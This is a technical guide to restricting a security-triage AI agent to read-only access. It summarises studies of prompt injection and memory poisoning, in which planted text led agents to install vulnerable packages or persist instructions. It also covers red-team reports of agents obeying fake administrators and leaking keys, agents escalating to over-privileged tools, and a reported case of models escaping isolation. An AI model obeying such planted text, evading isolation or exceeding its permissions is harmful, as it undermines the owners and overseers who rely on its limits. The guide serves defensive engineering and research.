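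The true share is probably lower. On a test set in which about half the tools were inconsistent, 96% of the detector's flags were correct. Inconsistent tools are much rarer in the full collection, so if the detector's error rates were the same there, about a third of its 1,907 flags would be wrong. Hundreds of tools would still behave differently from their descriptions. An owner should therefore read a tool's code, or run the tool on a copy of the data and check what changed.

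### Whether a change can be undone

Restoring the old value undoes a change only if nothing has acted on the new one. Trofimov and Novikov give the example of a company that withdraws an offer after a supplier has acted on it, which doesn't undo what the supplier did. Likewise, staff can fully reverse a false ticket closure if they catch it before the scheduling program runs that night. If they reopen the ticket the next day, the machine has already missed a round of patches. The owner should therefore note how soon other software acts on each change, using the chain of components from the blast-radius calculation.

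Staff also need a way to find out whether a change happened. If the connection fails during a tool call, the agent may not know whether the ticket system carried out the request. Trofimov and Novikov show that neither repeating nor reversing the request is safe, because repeating it may do the same thing twice and reversing it may undo something that never happened. They found that MCP's labels can't describe how to check or reverse a result, so the owner must find this out for each tool.

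### Stored memory

Like the notes on vulnerability records, an agent's stored memory can carry an attacker's instruction into later runs. The agent may keep the instruction as a rule or preference, according to *MemHarmBench* (2026). *Hidden in Memory* (2026) explains that the instruction can then influence how the agent handles files, runs code or uses tools.

Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, identify four ways that text gets into memory:

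- An outside text tells the agent to remember something, and the agent saves it.
- The agent's standing instructions tell it to save anything that seems useful.
- The agent's input grows too long or the session ends, and the system saves a summary.
- The agent turns a task it has finished into a procedure for next time.

An owner who looks only for a tool called "save memory" could miss the automatic summaries. The attacker's text also doesn't have to look like a command. A vulnerability record could state that a vendor's severity scores are two points too high, and an agent told to save useful facts might store this claim as background knowledge.

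Dash and colleagues tested two agent programs, OpenClaw and Hermes, on 3,240 cases, both running the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B. On average across attack types, OpenClaw stored the planted text in 34% of cases, and stored text influenced a later session 17% of the time. For Hermes, the figures were 67% and 65%. Multiplying the two rates for each attack type and then averaging gives an overall success rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes. Hermes saves more freely and loads its memory at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw has to search for a memory before using it. Because the study tested only one model, the gap between the programs is more informative than the exact rates.

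*Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) found this kind of attack harder to carry out on two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. In early trials, outside text rarely made the agents overwrite their own instruction and preference files. The researchers did not measure this systematically, and those files differ from the automatic notes that Dash and colleagues studied, so both results can be right.

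Gadgil and colleagues then planted text in the files themselves and ran each test ten times. One text told the agent to install an old version of the software library PyYAML that has known security flaws. Claude Opus 4.7 installed it in nine trials and GPT-5.5 in eight. GPT-5.2 never installed it, but moved the instruction into the file that Codex loads at the start of every session. Agents also didn't reliably remove attacks they recognised. Opus 4.7 refused every planted request to expose a private key, but left the text in the file each time, where a weaker model might later follow it.

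Deleting a bad memory can be difficult. *MemoryDojo* (2026) traced an instruction planted in an e-mail, which one system saved in the first session and still gave the agent before the twentieth. In another system, a search matched only harmless facts, but one of them linked to a planted entry, so the system retrieved that entry too. Staff would have to remove the entry, any copies of it, and any later notes based on it. The triage agent can avoid this problem by keeping no memory, since the inventory and tickets already hold what it needs from one day to the next.

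### Testing whether the task needs a permission

An owner can test whether a task needs a permission by removing the permission and running the task again. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) automated this test for coding agents. Software projects often include files of rules for these agents, and an attacker can add rules that require permissions the work doesn't need.

In the paper's main example, a developer asks an agent to rename a function, but a planted rule tells it to upload an archive to a stranger's server first. A language model translates the rule into three permissions: reading the archive, running the transfer program and connecting to the server. The agent renames the function once with all three permissions, then once with each permission removed in turn, always starting from the original project. Ordinary tests then check whether the renamed function works. With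 n permissions, this takes n + 1 runs.

Let A(C) be the set of operations that a configuration C allows, and let C₋ₚ be the same configuration without permission p. Aletheia counts p as unnecessary for the task if three conditions hold:

1. The software passes its tests after a run under C.
2. It also passes after a run under C₋ₚ.
3. A(C₋ₚ) is strictly smaller than A(C).

The third condition catches overlapping permissions. Removing permission to read one file proves nothing if the agent can still read the whole folder.

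Aletheia flagged all 314 attack rules in the test and 3 of the 85 harmless ones. Testing a harmless rule took 44 seconds and cost $0.22 on average. The researchers used one model, GPT-5.5, and one task, renaming a function. Renaming a function requires so few permissions that most additional ones will look unnecessary, so the perfect detection rate may not carry over to harder tasks. A permission that is useless for renaming might still be essential for publishing the software.

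The method has two further limits. An agent with two editing tools may need only one of them, and it doesn't matter which, so permissions that are unnecessary individually can't always be removed together. A failed run also doesn't prove that the agent needed the missing permission, because agents fail for other reasons too.

The triage agent's owner can run the same test on records from past days, which should include unusual ones, such as a day when a supplier withdrew a record. A ranking has no ready-made software tests, so the owner must set a standard beforehand, for example that the top 50 places include every flaw analysts marked urgent that day. The agent's own claim that it needs a permission shouldn't count as evidence, since planted text could have prompted it.

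If the agent fails a run after the owner removes a permission, the owner should repeat the run, because the failure may have been due to chance. Suppose the agent misses the standard in 5% of runs even with every permission. If the owner tests ten unnecessary permissions with one run each, the chance that at least one will wrongly seem necessary is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. After the individual tests, the owner should remove all the apparently unnecessary permissions together and run the task again. If that run fails, the owner can restore the narrowest permission that makes the task work, such as a ticket search rather than free-form SQL.

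### Why the agent should not choose

An owner could instead grant every permission and trust the agent to use the weakest tool that does the job. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents do that. They wrote 544 simulated tasks, each with three weaker tools and three more powerful ones. Any of the six could complete the task. The weaker tools returned a temporary error on first use, such as a lost connection, but worked when the agent tried again. They counted a task against the agent if it used a stronger tool before trying all three weaker ones.

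Six of the eleven models did so in more than 30% of tasks. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, and below 10% for GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet. Claude's was the lowest, at about 2.6% when calculated from the results by type of risk. In one task, a small model tried to enrol a student through the normal system, got a temporary error, and switched to an administrator's tool that bypassed every check. GPT-5.2 also tended to switch after errors. It chose a stronger tool first in 5 tasks, after trying one weaker tool in 13, and after trying two in 35.

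These rates would probably be lower with tools that rarely fail. But the test involved no attacker. An attacker who controls the text an agent reads could give it a reason to use the stronger tool, or describe the weaker one as broken.

Yang and colleagues tried three remedies:

- **Training against harmful requests.** This made two small models much more likely to refuse such requests, but had little effect on their choice of tools. One model's rate of unnecessary use fell from 68.8% to 62.5%, while the other's rose from 50.4% to 60.7%.
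- **Prompting.** Instructions to prefer weaker tools and retry them after errors reduced the rate, but helped less once tools began to fail.
- **Training on tool choice.** The models first studied worked examples, then practised with rewards for finishing with weaker tools and penalties for switching too early. Qwen3-8B's rate fell to 27.0%, with almost no loss on general tests.

Training on tool choice worked best, but Qwen3-8B still used a stronger tool unnecessarily in more than a quarter of tasks. The owner can prevent this by removing the stronger tool.

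### The triage agent's minimum permissions

Assuming the tests on past days confirm the last column of the write-channel table, the triage agent needs only four permissions.

| Permission | Limit |
|---|---|
| Read new vulnerability records | The day's 500 records, without following their links |
| Search the inventory | Product, version, number of machines and their importance, from stored scan results |
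| Search open tickets | Product, status and date, without comments |
| Return one ranking | Text only, which other software saves as a new file each day |

The agent uses its own account rather than an analyst's, and it has no shell, free-form SQL, file access or stored memory. The inventory limit allows only stored results, so a search can't start a new scan. The agent can't open links because fetching a page brings in more untrusted text and can send data out, a danger that a later section covers. The owner should repeat the inventory of what the agent can change whenever a supplier updates a tool, since a new version can add a write channel even if the tool's description stays the same.

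## Enforcing read-only access outside the model

The triage agent's four permissions limit it only if something blocks every other request. If planted text in a vulnerability record leads the model to try to close a ticket, the owner could stop the attempt in four places, which the table lists from weakest to strongest.

| Where the restriction is | What refuses the request | What it fails to stop |
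|---|---|---|
| A sentence in the prompt | The model | Any text that persuades the model |
| A hidden or removed tool | The software that passes on tool calls | Writes through another tool that uses the same credential |
| A filter on tool calls | A program between the agent and the service | Writes that its rules don't recognise, or that go around it |
| A credential without write permission | The database or service that holds the data | Writes to other systems, and mistakes in the permissions |

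An owner can use all four, but only the last removes the permission. With the other three, the agent may still hold a credential that can close tickets, so a mistake by the model or a bug in the surrounding software can let the request through.

### Prompts and second models

Telling a model not to make changes is easy and prevents some accidents, but in LogJack one model still issued the planted command in 30% of trials after being told this. Some owners add a second model to review what the first one reads or does, but an attacker's text can mislead the second model too.

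NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* describes six months of agent assessments by the company's red team, a group that attacks systems to find their weaknesses. The agents ranged from simple coding tools to assistants that run all the time. The most common safeguard was a prompt telling the model to avoid risky behaviour, sometimes with a second model as judge, and the testers reliably got past both. Agents regularly obeyed testers who claimed to be administrators or to be debugging, and one wrote and ran a program that gave the testers remote control of its machine. The testers also led agents to reveal secrets in small steps, or hid harmful actions in routine work. For example, a judging model tends to allow commands that run tests or install packages because developers use them constantly, but an attacker who controls the tests or the package can use those commands to run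 any code.

Most of these agents were connected to a chat, so the testers could adjust their approach after each reply, which someone who plants text in a vulnerability record can't do.

When the testers could exploit an agent, they usually found some of the same four weaknesses:

- People who had no business with the agent could give it requests.
- Its tools could run arbitrary code.
- It could connect to any address outside the organisation.
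- It could read its own passwords and access keys.

Several agents held individual users' credentials but answered anyone on the internal network. The testers could misuse those credentials through the agent, and could often copy them for use elsewhere. The triage agent avoids the first weakness because it starts on a schedule and takes no messages. Whether it has the other weaknesses depends on its tools, network and credentials.

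### Hidden and removed tools

Removing a tool is safer than hiding it from the model. If the software only leaves the ticket-closing tool off the model's tool list, the ticket connector may still run the tool when a request names it, and planted text can supply that name. Removing the tool's code from the connector prevents this. The owner also has to check the remaining tools, because a shell with the same credential could still close the ticket.

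Some software uses Model Context Protocol (MCP) labels, such as "read-only", to decide which tools to offer or approve. The project that maintains the standard explained in March that every such label is only a hint (Model Context Protocol, 2026). When developers first proposed the labels, one of the protocol's creators asked how a program could use information it couldn't trust. The compromise was to let each program decide how much to rely on a label, based on what it knows about the supplier. Programs should assume that an unlabeled tool can make destructive changes, but some apply this rule more strictly than others.

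The Model Context Protocol reference manual, *Class ToolAnnotations*, says that programs should never base decisions about using a tool on labels from an untrusted server. Labels are still useful for deciding when to ask a user for confirmation. Model Context Protocol recommends network controls or isolation to guarantee that a tool can't send data out.

### Filters and failed read-only modes

A filter checks each tool call after the model makes it. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control* describes guidance by Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, and by Gee Rittenhouse and three specialists from Amazon Web Services. They consider default-deny, which refuses every call that no rule allows, the most important design pattern for securing agents. Default-deny still works when planted text has misled the model.

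Default-deny suits calls with a fixed format. A filter can easily check that a ticket search contains only a product, a status and a date. Free-form SQL or shell commands are much harder to check, because the filter has to predict what another program will do with them. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* adds that a filter can inspect the command that starts a program but can't control what the program does next. Attackers often use an approved tool to run a restricted one.

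A PostgreSQL database connector that Anthropic published as a reference example shows how a read-only mode can fail. The connector let agents run any query but was supposed to prevent changes, so it placed each query in a read-only transaction. A transaction is a group of database commands that take effect together, and PostgreSQL refuses most changes inside one marked read-only. PostgreSQL enforced this correctly, but the connector accepted several commands in a single request. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) explains that a request could therefore end the read-only transaction early and then change or delete data.

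The flaw was present in the first version, released on 19 November 2024, and an independent researcher reported it eight days later. Datadog reported it again on 1 April 2025 and supplied a fix. The software company Zed Industries corrected its own version on 9 April. On 29 May, Anthropic corrected the source code and archived the project, but it never released the corrected version for download. In August, people were still downloading the flawed package about 21,000 times a week.

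An account without write permission would have prevented the deletions, and Datadog recommends one in any case. It wouldn't have prevented all interference, because the connector reused database connections. One request could set a one-millisecond time limit, and any later query on that connection that took longer would fail, even if it came from another user. With the fix, the connector accepts only one command per request and closes the connection afterwards.

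Other connectors have failed in similar ways. OSV's *CVE-2025-59333* describes one that checked whether a request began like a read, even though more commands could follow. Sawicki's *CVE-2026-48774* reports that ProxySQL, a program that sits between applications and databases, had a "read-only" tool that relied on a weak list of forbidden text.

AWS corrected its PostgreSQL connector in September 2026. AWS's *CVE-2026-85787* (2026) disclosed that the connector's list of forbidden SQL was incomplete, so a request could change data in read-only mode. Five days later, AWS's *CVE-2026-87911* (2026) disclosed that a request could also run operating-system commands on some database servers. Exploiting the second flaw required the connector's account to be a superuser, which bypasses the database's permission checks, or to have permission to run programs on the server. An account that could only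 read a few tables would have prevented this. Both notices call such an account the strongest control, because the database enforces the account's limits regardless of the SQL it receives.

### Read-only transactions and read-only accounts

An administrator can make all of a PostgreSQL role's (account's) transactions read-only by default, but this is much weaker than removing the role's write permission. According to PostgreSQL's *SET TRANSACTION* manual page, a read-only transaction blocks commands that insert, update or delete rows in permanent tables, and commands that create, alter or drop anything, but it "does not prevent all writes to disk". For example, a read-only transaction can still write to temporary tables.

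The larger problem is that the role can turn the default off. The postgresqlco.nf guide *default_transaction_read_only* says the setting is mainly useful for preventing accidental changes and is "not really a security setting". In the mailing-list thread *BEGIN WORK READ ONLY* (Fuhr and Lane, 2006), Michael Fuhr recommended the setting for avoiding mistakes but considered explicit permissions more secure.

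An administrator who checks only the permissions granted directly to a PostgreSQL role can miss others. PostgreSQL's *GRANT* explains that a role also has the permissions of any role it belongs to and those of PUBLIC, a group that includes every role. PostgreSQL's *Privileges* lists what PUBLIC receives by default, including permission to create temporary tables and to call any new function.

Functions can give a read-only role a way to write. A function normally runs with its caller's permissions, so it can't change anything the caller couldn't. But a function marked SECURITY DEFINER runs with its owner's permissions, according to PostgreSQL's *CREATE FUNCTION* documentation. Suppose an administrator has written such a function to remove retired machines from the inventory. A role that can call it can delete machines with a SELECT query, even without permission to delete rows.

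A read-only transaction would stop that deletion, since the function runs inside the same transaction. Using both protections therefore makes sense. The role's permissions still apply if someone turns off the read-only default, and the default can block writes from a function the administrator overlooked, provided the agent can't send SQL that changes the default.

### Setting up the triage agent

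The triage agent has its own identity on every system and shares it with no person or other program, so its permissions don't change when an analyst leaves or gains new responsibilities. Logs also show which actions came from the agent, and staff can suspend it without locking anyone else out.

**Database.** Suppose a PostgreSQL database called `secdata` holds the vulnerability records and the inventory's stored scan results. The agent reads them through two views, which are saved queries that look like tables. One view leaves out the records' links and credit lines, and the other gives machine counts but not machine names. An administrator who owns the underlying tables could run the following SQL and set up the role's login method separately.

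```sql
BEGIN;

CREATE ROLE triage_agent LOGIN;
CREATE SCHEMA triage;

CREATE VIEW triage.new_records AS
  SELECT cve_id, description, product, versions, severity
  FROM vuln.records
  WHERE received_on = current_date;

CREATE VIEW triage.machine_counts AS
  SELECT product, version, importance, count(*) AS machines
  FROM inventory.scan_results
  GROUP BY product, version, importance;

-- Withdraw permissions that every role may have
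REVOKE TEMPORARY ON DATABASE secdata FROM PUBLIC;
REVOKE CREATE ON SCHEMA public FROM PUBLIC;
REVOKE EXECUTE ON ALL ROUTINES IN SCHEMA public FROM PUBLIC;

-- Grant what the agent needs
GRANT CONNECT ON DATABASE secdata TO triage_agent;
GRANT USAGE ON SCHEMA triage TO triage_agent;
GRANT SELECT ON triage.new_records, triage.machine_counts
  TO triage_agent;

-- Guard against accidental writes
ALTER ROLE triage_agent SET default_transaction_read_only = on;

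COMMIT;
```

A schema is a named group of tables, views and functions, and USAGE lets the role look up the objects in it. The agent needs no permission on the underlying tables, because PostgreSQL by default checks the view owner's permissions on them. This default becomes dangerous if someone later grants the agent UPDATE on `new_records`, because PostgreSQL can pass changes to a simple view on to its table, and the agent could then edit the vulnerability records themselves.

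The three REVOKE commands affect every role in the database, so the administrator should first find out which other programs rely on those permissions, then grant them back individually. CYBERTEC's *Abusing SECURITY DEFINER functions in PostgreSQL* recommends revoking the general permissions to create objects in the `public` schema and to call SECURITY DEFINER functions. The third REVOKE covers only functions that already exist in that schema, so every role will be able to call new ones unless the administrator changes the default permissions or revokes the permission for each new function.

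Someone who could send free-form SQL through this role could still make a few lasting changes. By default, a PostgreSQL role can change its own password and default settings, and store files in the database as "large objects". The agent's database tools therefore send only fixed queries and pass the product and version as separate values that the database never runs as commands.

**Ticket service.** The tickets are in a separate web service, which accepts a temporary key, called a token, with each request. The agent's token allows it only to read tickets. If the service has no permission narrower than "read tickets", the search tool removes titles and comments from the results before the model receives them.

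NVIDIA's red team recommends issuing short-lived tokens that cover only the task and revoking them as soon as it ends. If a run takes 20 minutes, the owner could set the token to expire after 30. An attacker who copied it could then use it for at most half an hour, rather than up to 90 days with a 90-day token. Expiry doesn't limit what the agent can do during the run, so the token must also be read-only.

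Neither the model nor the program that runs it should ever hold the token. NVIDIA's testers found keys in settings files, command histories and code repositories. Even where network controls stopped them from sending keys out, they got agents to reveal the keys in the chat. The search tool should therefore run as a separate process, under its own operating-system account. A small launcher program requests the token and passes it to that process. The agent must not be able to use the launcher's credential, because it could then request a token with wider permissions.

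**Files.** The model has no file tools, but the program that runs it must read its own code and settings from disk. The owner provides these through a read-only mount, a part of the file system that the operating system prevents the program from changing. The program can write temporary files to one scratch directory. The operating system blocks programs stored there from running, and the launcher empties the directory after each run so that no data from that run's records is left for the next one.

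The operating system applies write limits to every process the agent's program starts, including any that a filter on tool calls would miss. Without these limits, an attacker can use a tool that only writes files to get code to run. According to NVIDIA's red team, an attacker could add commands to a shell's startup file, and another process would later run them.

**Configuration files.** The standing instructions, tool list and schedule stay on the read-only mount, and an administrator edits them from a different account. NVIDIA recommends that the agent never be able to change such files, even with a user's approval. It allows case-by-case approval for some less sensitive actions, but the triage agent runs unattended, so the operating system should refuse anything outside the rules. The owner should also check where the program loads settings from. Many coding agents load instructions from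 their working directory, and if that were the scratch directory, the agent could write its own instructions.

A read-only mount depends on the operating system's isolation, which can have flaws. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how, during internal cybersecurity tests in July 2026, OpenAI's models got past controls meant to isolate them from the internet and compromised parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. The database and ticket service should therefore enforce their own limits, so that an agent that escapes its isolation still has no credential that lets it write to either one.

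### Acceptance tests

Before the triage agent handles real records, a script should try to make changes in the database and ticket service using the agent's credentials. The script should connect to both directly, bypassing the model and the agent's tools, because either might block a request that the database or ticket service would have accepted.

The tester creates a dummy vulnerability record, machine and ticket, so that a failed test does no damage. The tester should first use an administrator's account to make each change on the dummies and then reverse it. Otherwise a typo or a lost connection could be mistaken for a refusal.

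| Attempt with the agent's credentials | What a pass looks like |
|---|---|
| Turn off the read-only default, then change the dummy record through `new_records` | "Permission denied", and the record is unchanged |
| Read or change `inventory.scan_results` directly | "Permission denied" |
| Create a permanent table, then a temporary one | "Permission denied" for both |
| Call a SECURITY DEFINER function that changes the dummy machine | "Permission denied", and the machine is unchanged |
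| Use the search tool with a piece of SQL as the product name | No matches, and nothing else happens |
| Close the dummy ticket, comment on it and change its date | The service recognises the token but refuses each request, and the ticket's history shows no change |
| Use yesterday's token, then ask for one that can write | The service rejects the old token, and the request for a new one fails |
| Edit the instructions, tool list, schedule and program code | The operating system refuses, and the files are unchanged |
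| Save a file in the scratch directory, then try to run it | The file saves but won't run, and it is gone before the next run |

A refused write counts as a pass only if it was refused for lack of permission. If the tester leaves the read-only default on, PostgreSQL reports that it can't update data in a read-only transaction. That message appears even if someone has wrongly granted the role permission to update the view, so it isn't a pass. Likewise, web services usually return code 401 when they don't accept a token and 403 when they accept it but don't allow the request. A 401 response to an attempt to close the ticket might only mean that the token had expired.

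The agent must still be able to work, so the script should use the same credentials to read both views, search the tickets and check that the results include the dummies. It should then check that titles, comments and other excluded fields are absent.

For functions, the tester can ask the database for a full list instead of relying on the administrator's memory:

```sql
SELECT p.oid::regprocedure
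FROM pg_proc AS p
WHERE p.prosecdef
  AND has_function_privilege('triage_agent', p.oid, 'EXECUTE');
```

This lists the SECURITY DEFINER functions that the role has permission to call. The check passes if the list is empty. Otherwise, an administrator should read each function's code or revoke the role's permission to call it. The command `\dp triage.*` in psql, PostgreSQL's command-line program, shows the permissions on the two views. The agent's entry for each view should contain only `r`, for read.

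These tests need repeating only when something changes, because the same permissions give the same result each time. Like the inventory of write channels, they need repeating after a software update, but also after any change in permissions. For example, an administrator could give the agent extra access during an emergency and forget to remove it. The launcher can run the script each morning with new credentials and start the agent only if every test passes.

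## What workflows lose when the agent cannot write

Once the triage agent passes its acceptance tests, it can read, search and rank, but it can't change anything. People or ordinary software must do the work that needs write access. That work may happen later or take up a person's time. In the worst case it doesn't get done, because nobody else can do it in time or at a reasonable cost.

### Five functions and what replaces them

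| Function | What a read-only agent can still do | What the workflow loses |
|---|---|---|
| Recording findings | Return a report, which other software saves | Almost nothing, or a short delay if staff copy findings into tickets |
| Closing false alarms | List the alarms that look false, with reasons | Labour: a person checks and closes each one |
| Merging duplicates | Group matching tickets in the report | Labour, which can usually wait |
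| Remembering past decisions | Look up decisions that staff have recorded | Labour if staff record them, otherwise the task |
| Applying fixes | Describe a fix and how to check it | Delay and labour, or the task if only an immediate fix would help |

Leaving a false alarm open wastes some effort, but it is safer than closing a real ticket by mistake. At worst, the scheduling program patches a machine that didn't need it, whereas a wrongly closed ticket leaves a machine unpatched. Duplicates do even less harm, since the report can show five tickets about one flaw as a single line before anyone merges them.

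Memory is harder to replace. Suppose an analyst decides that flaws in a certain product can wait because it runs only on isolated test machines. An agent with stored memory could apply that decision to every later record about the product. A read-only agent will rank the next such flaw too high unless the analyst also edits the inventory it reads, once, to lower the machines' importance. The agent also loses, after each run, any lessons that no person thinks to write down, such as which searches tend to find a misnamed product.

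Workflows lose the most when the agent can't apply fixes, because repair often involves trial and error. *SHIELDS* (2026) describes a group of agents that correct insecure operating-system settings. One agent can run commands and edit files on the machine, and by default it gets three attempts at each problem. Two others review its proposals for quality and side effects and can send them back. A read-only agent could propose the first fix but couldn't find out whether it worked. A person would have to apply it, report the result and perhaps repeat this twice more.

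Some agents that appear to need write access mainly need broader read access. *Deploy, Calibrate, Monitor, Heal* (2026) describes an agent that maintains Elasticsearch, a search database, and makes its own repairs. Its designers gave it access to the underlying machine because of an 18-hour outage that nobody could resolve without finding old data another database had left on the disk. The command that finds such data only measures disk use, so a read-only agent with a view of the whole disk could have found it, and an administrator could then have decided what to delete.

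*Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) recommends keeping separate records of the diagnosis, the proposed change, its authorised execution and the verified recovery. Recovery needs its own check because a repair command can finish without an error and still leave the service broken. Separate records also let an owner see which step is slow. If diagnosis takes ten minutes and recovery takes two days, the owner can look at the steps in between before deciding that the agent needs more permissions.

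### What NetInjectBench measured

Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues (2026), in *NetInjectBench*, measured both how many unsafe actions a restriction prevents and how much legitimate work it stops. Their benchmark, from July, imitates the work of running a computer network. Each of its 130 scenarios gives the agent a task from an operator and a piece of text from the workplace, such as a ticket note, log extract or chat message. There are four kinds:

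- 40 ordinary tasks with no attack
- 40 weak attacks, in which the text openly tells the agent to ignore policy
- 40 strong attacks, in which the text makes a plausible claim, for example that a manager has already approved a change
- 10 approved changes, in which a genuine approval record authorises the agent to change a device

The agent has six mock tools. Four read logs, measurements, written procedures and the network's internal layout, one opens an incident ticket, and one changes a device's configuration. Each scenario ends after the agent chooses one tool call. Running three small open-weight models (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama3.1-8B and Mistral-7B) through the scenarios gave 240 attack trials and 30 approved-change trials.

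| Defence | Unsafe actions, weak attacks | Unsafe actions, strong attacks | Unsafe actions, all attacks | Approved changes made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.50% | 97.50% | 82.50% | 30 of 30 |
| Safety instructions in the prompt | 13.45% | 37.82% | 25.63% | 30 of 30 |
| The same, repeated after the text | 10.83% | 32.50% | 21.67% | Not tested |
| Markers around the untrusted text | 8.33% | 28.33% | 18.33% | Not tested |
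| A second check by the same model, without the text | 5.00% | 15.00% | 10.00% | Not tested |
| Change tool blocked outright | 5.00% | 5.00% | 5.00% | 0 of 30 |
| Policy gate | 0% | 0% | 0% | 30 of 30 |

Without a defence, the models took 198 unsafe actions in 240 attack trials. Of these, 186 were unapproved configuration changes and 12 were reads of the network's layout, which could reveal sensitive information. Blocking the change tool prevented all 186 changes but none of the reads, leaving 12 unsafe actions in 240 trials (5.00%). Safety instructions prevented only one of the 12 reads.

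The block also stopped all 30 approved changes, which the models had made correctly without it. Shayoni and colleagues conclude that a simple block isn't practical for network operations, because some changes are both necessary and authorised. But the benchmark scores only what the agent does. In a real organisation, an engineer could still make an approved change by hand, so the block would add manual work and some delay. The delay could be long if the engineer missed the agreed maintenance window and had to wait for the next one.

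The block was also narrower than a full write restriction, because the agent could still open tickets, which the benchmark counts as a useful action in many scenarios. A fully read-only agent would lose that action too.

With the change tool blocked, the final action was useful in 94.17% of attack trials, against 16.67% with no defence, but most of this improvement came from the software substituting actions rather than from the models making better choices. When the block refused a change, the software substituted a harmless action, with fetching logs as its first choice, and the benchmark could count that as useful. This happened in 77.50% of the attack trials.

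### How the gate kept the approved changes

A policy gate is ordinary software that allows or refuses a proposed action by fixed rules, without asking a model. The gate in NetInjectBench allows a configuration change only if a separate approval record meets all of these conditions:

1. The change has approved status.
2. The maintenance window is open.
3. The tool, the device and the exact configuration patch all match the ones approved.
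4. The record has a change request number.

If any condition fails, the gate blocks the change and runs a harmless action instead. It allowed all 30 approved changes and no unsafe actions in the 240 attack trials, so the 95% confidence interval for the rate of unsafe actions extends up to 1.58%. It also blocked the 12 reads of the network's layout, though the paper explains the rule for reads in much less detail.

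The test assumed that attackers could put any claim into a ticket or chat message but could not alter the approval records. That assumption matters more than the interval. None of the attacks had a matching approval, so the gate would have refused the unapproved changes whichever model proposed them. If an attacker could create an approval for their own device and patch, the gate would allow the malicious change every time. An outdated or wrongly completed record could have the same effect.

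Shayoni and colleagues also gave the gate 10 correct approval records and 90 with one or two wrong details, such as an expired window or a different device. The gate allowed the 10 and refused the 90, which confirms that the code applies its rules correctly. However, a forged record with every detail right would still pass.

An organisation that wants such a gate must therefore keep approvals in a system that neither the agent nor outsiders can write to. This is easy to get wrong. Suppose anyone can open a ticket by e-mail, and the ticket system copies a line such as "Status: approved" from the message into the field the gate reads. An attacker could then approve their own change with one e-mail.

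The percentages for the weaker defences depend heavily on the model. With the second check, Qwen took an unsafe action in 28.75% of attack trials, Mistral in 1.25% and Llama in none. The scenarios were invented, and larger models would probably resist more of these attacks. Workflows would lose just as much under the outright block, though, because even a strong model can't use a blocked tool.

### Two hours a day

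Suppose 60 of the triage agent's 500 daily records need a ticket change, such as closing a false alarm or merging a duplicate. If a person spends two minutes on each, the write restriction adds two hours of manual work a day.

Whether that is a small loss depends first on how much work the agent still saves. If a person would need three minutes to assess each record, ranking all 500 by hand would take 25 hours of work a day. Making the ticket changes by hand would bring the total to 27 hours. The read-only agent saves 25 of those hours, or 93%, and leaves the other 7% to a person.

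Losing write access matters more for an agent whose job is mostly to make changes. If its only task is to close 5,000 false alarms a day, and a person needs two minutes to check and close each one, withholding write access leaves about 167 hours of work a day, or about 21 people on eight-hour shifts. The agent would be nearly useless without some other way to make the changes.

| Case | Changes to make | Minutes each | Hours of work |
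|---|---|---|---|
| Triage agent, ordinary day | 60 | 2 | 2 |
| Monday, if nobody worked at the weekend | 180 | 2 | 6 |
| Ordinary day, but staff must investigate each change | 60 | 10 | 10 |
| Agent that only closes false alarms | 5,000 | 2 | 167 |

The two-minute estimate is based on a report that gives the ticket number, the proposed change and the evidence for it. If the report says only that some tickets look like duplicates, staff have to search for them, and the time needed could easily rise to ten hours. Improving the report may therefore save more time than restoring a permission. Staff who approve each change in a few seconds without reading the evidence also save time, but they remove most of the protection.

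An owner can also compare the cost of this labour with the damage the restriction prevents. At an invented rate of $60 an hour, two hours of staff time a day costs $120. If an unrestricted agent would be manipulated on a fraction p of days, causing D dollars of damage each time, the restriction saves money on average when p × D is more than 120. At one day in a thousand, D would have to exceed $120,000. An intrusion through an unpatched machine could cost far more than that, but reopening 3,000 wrongly closed tickets the same morning would cost much less. The owner can't measure p well, so this calculation is most useful for spotting clear cases. For example, if the worst possible write is a misplaced label on a ticket, the restriction probably isn't worth two hours of staff time a day.

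### The case for letting agents act

People who want agents to have more freedom argue that tight limits remove the reason for using them. In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, a guide from the security company Sophos, McKerchar writes that practitioners want agents to read their data, understand outside information and take action, and that pilot programmes fail when their agents are "over-constrained to the point of ineffectiveness". He gives no examples or figures, but he has no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem, since most of his guide recommends ways to restrict agents. He also lists drawbacks of those restrictions, including that tools with fixed formats prevent an agent from improvising and that each new integration needs its own tool definition.

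When an agent lacks a permission it needs, the task fails or has to wait for a person. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested software that reads a description of an office task and decides which of 15 permissions to give the agent. On 100 test tasks, a small model trained for this purpose withheld at least one necessary permission 21% of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 11% of the time, but it also granted unnecessary permissions in 42% of tasks, compared with 23% for the small model.

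Noyan decided beforehand that a usable system must withhold needed permissions in fewer than 10% of tasks, and that at least 90% of the permissions it granted must be needed. He tried each model with six settings, and none of the twelve combinations met both conditions. When he bypassed the model and relied on fixed rules against risky combinations of permissions, the rules cut the exposure of three invented departments by only 11.5% to 13.6%, but blocked 6% to 31% of their legitimate tasks.

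*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that least-privilege systems should be judged not only by the attacks they prevent but also by their wrongful refusals and the delay and burden they impose on users. A benchmark that counts only unsafe actions would give its top score to an agent that does nothing.

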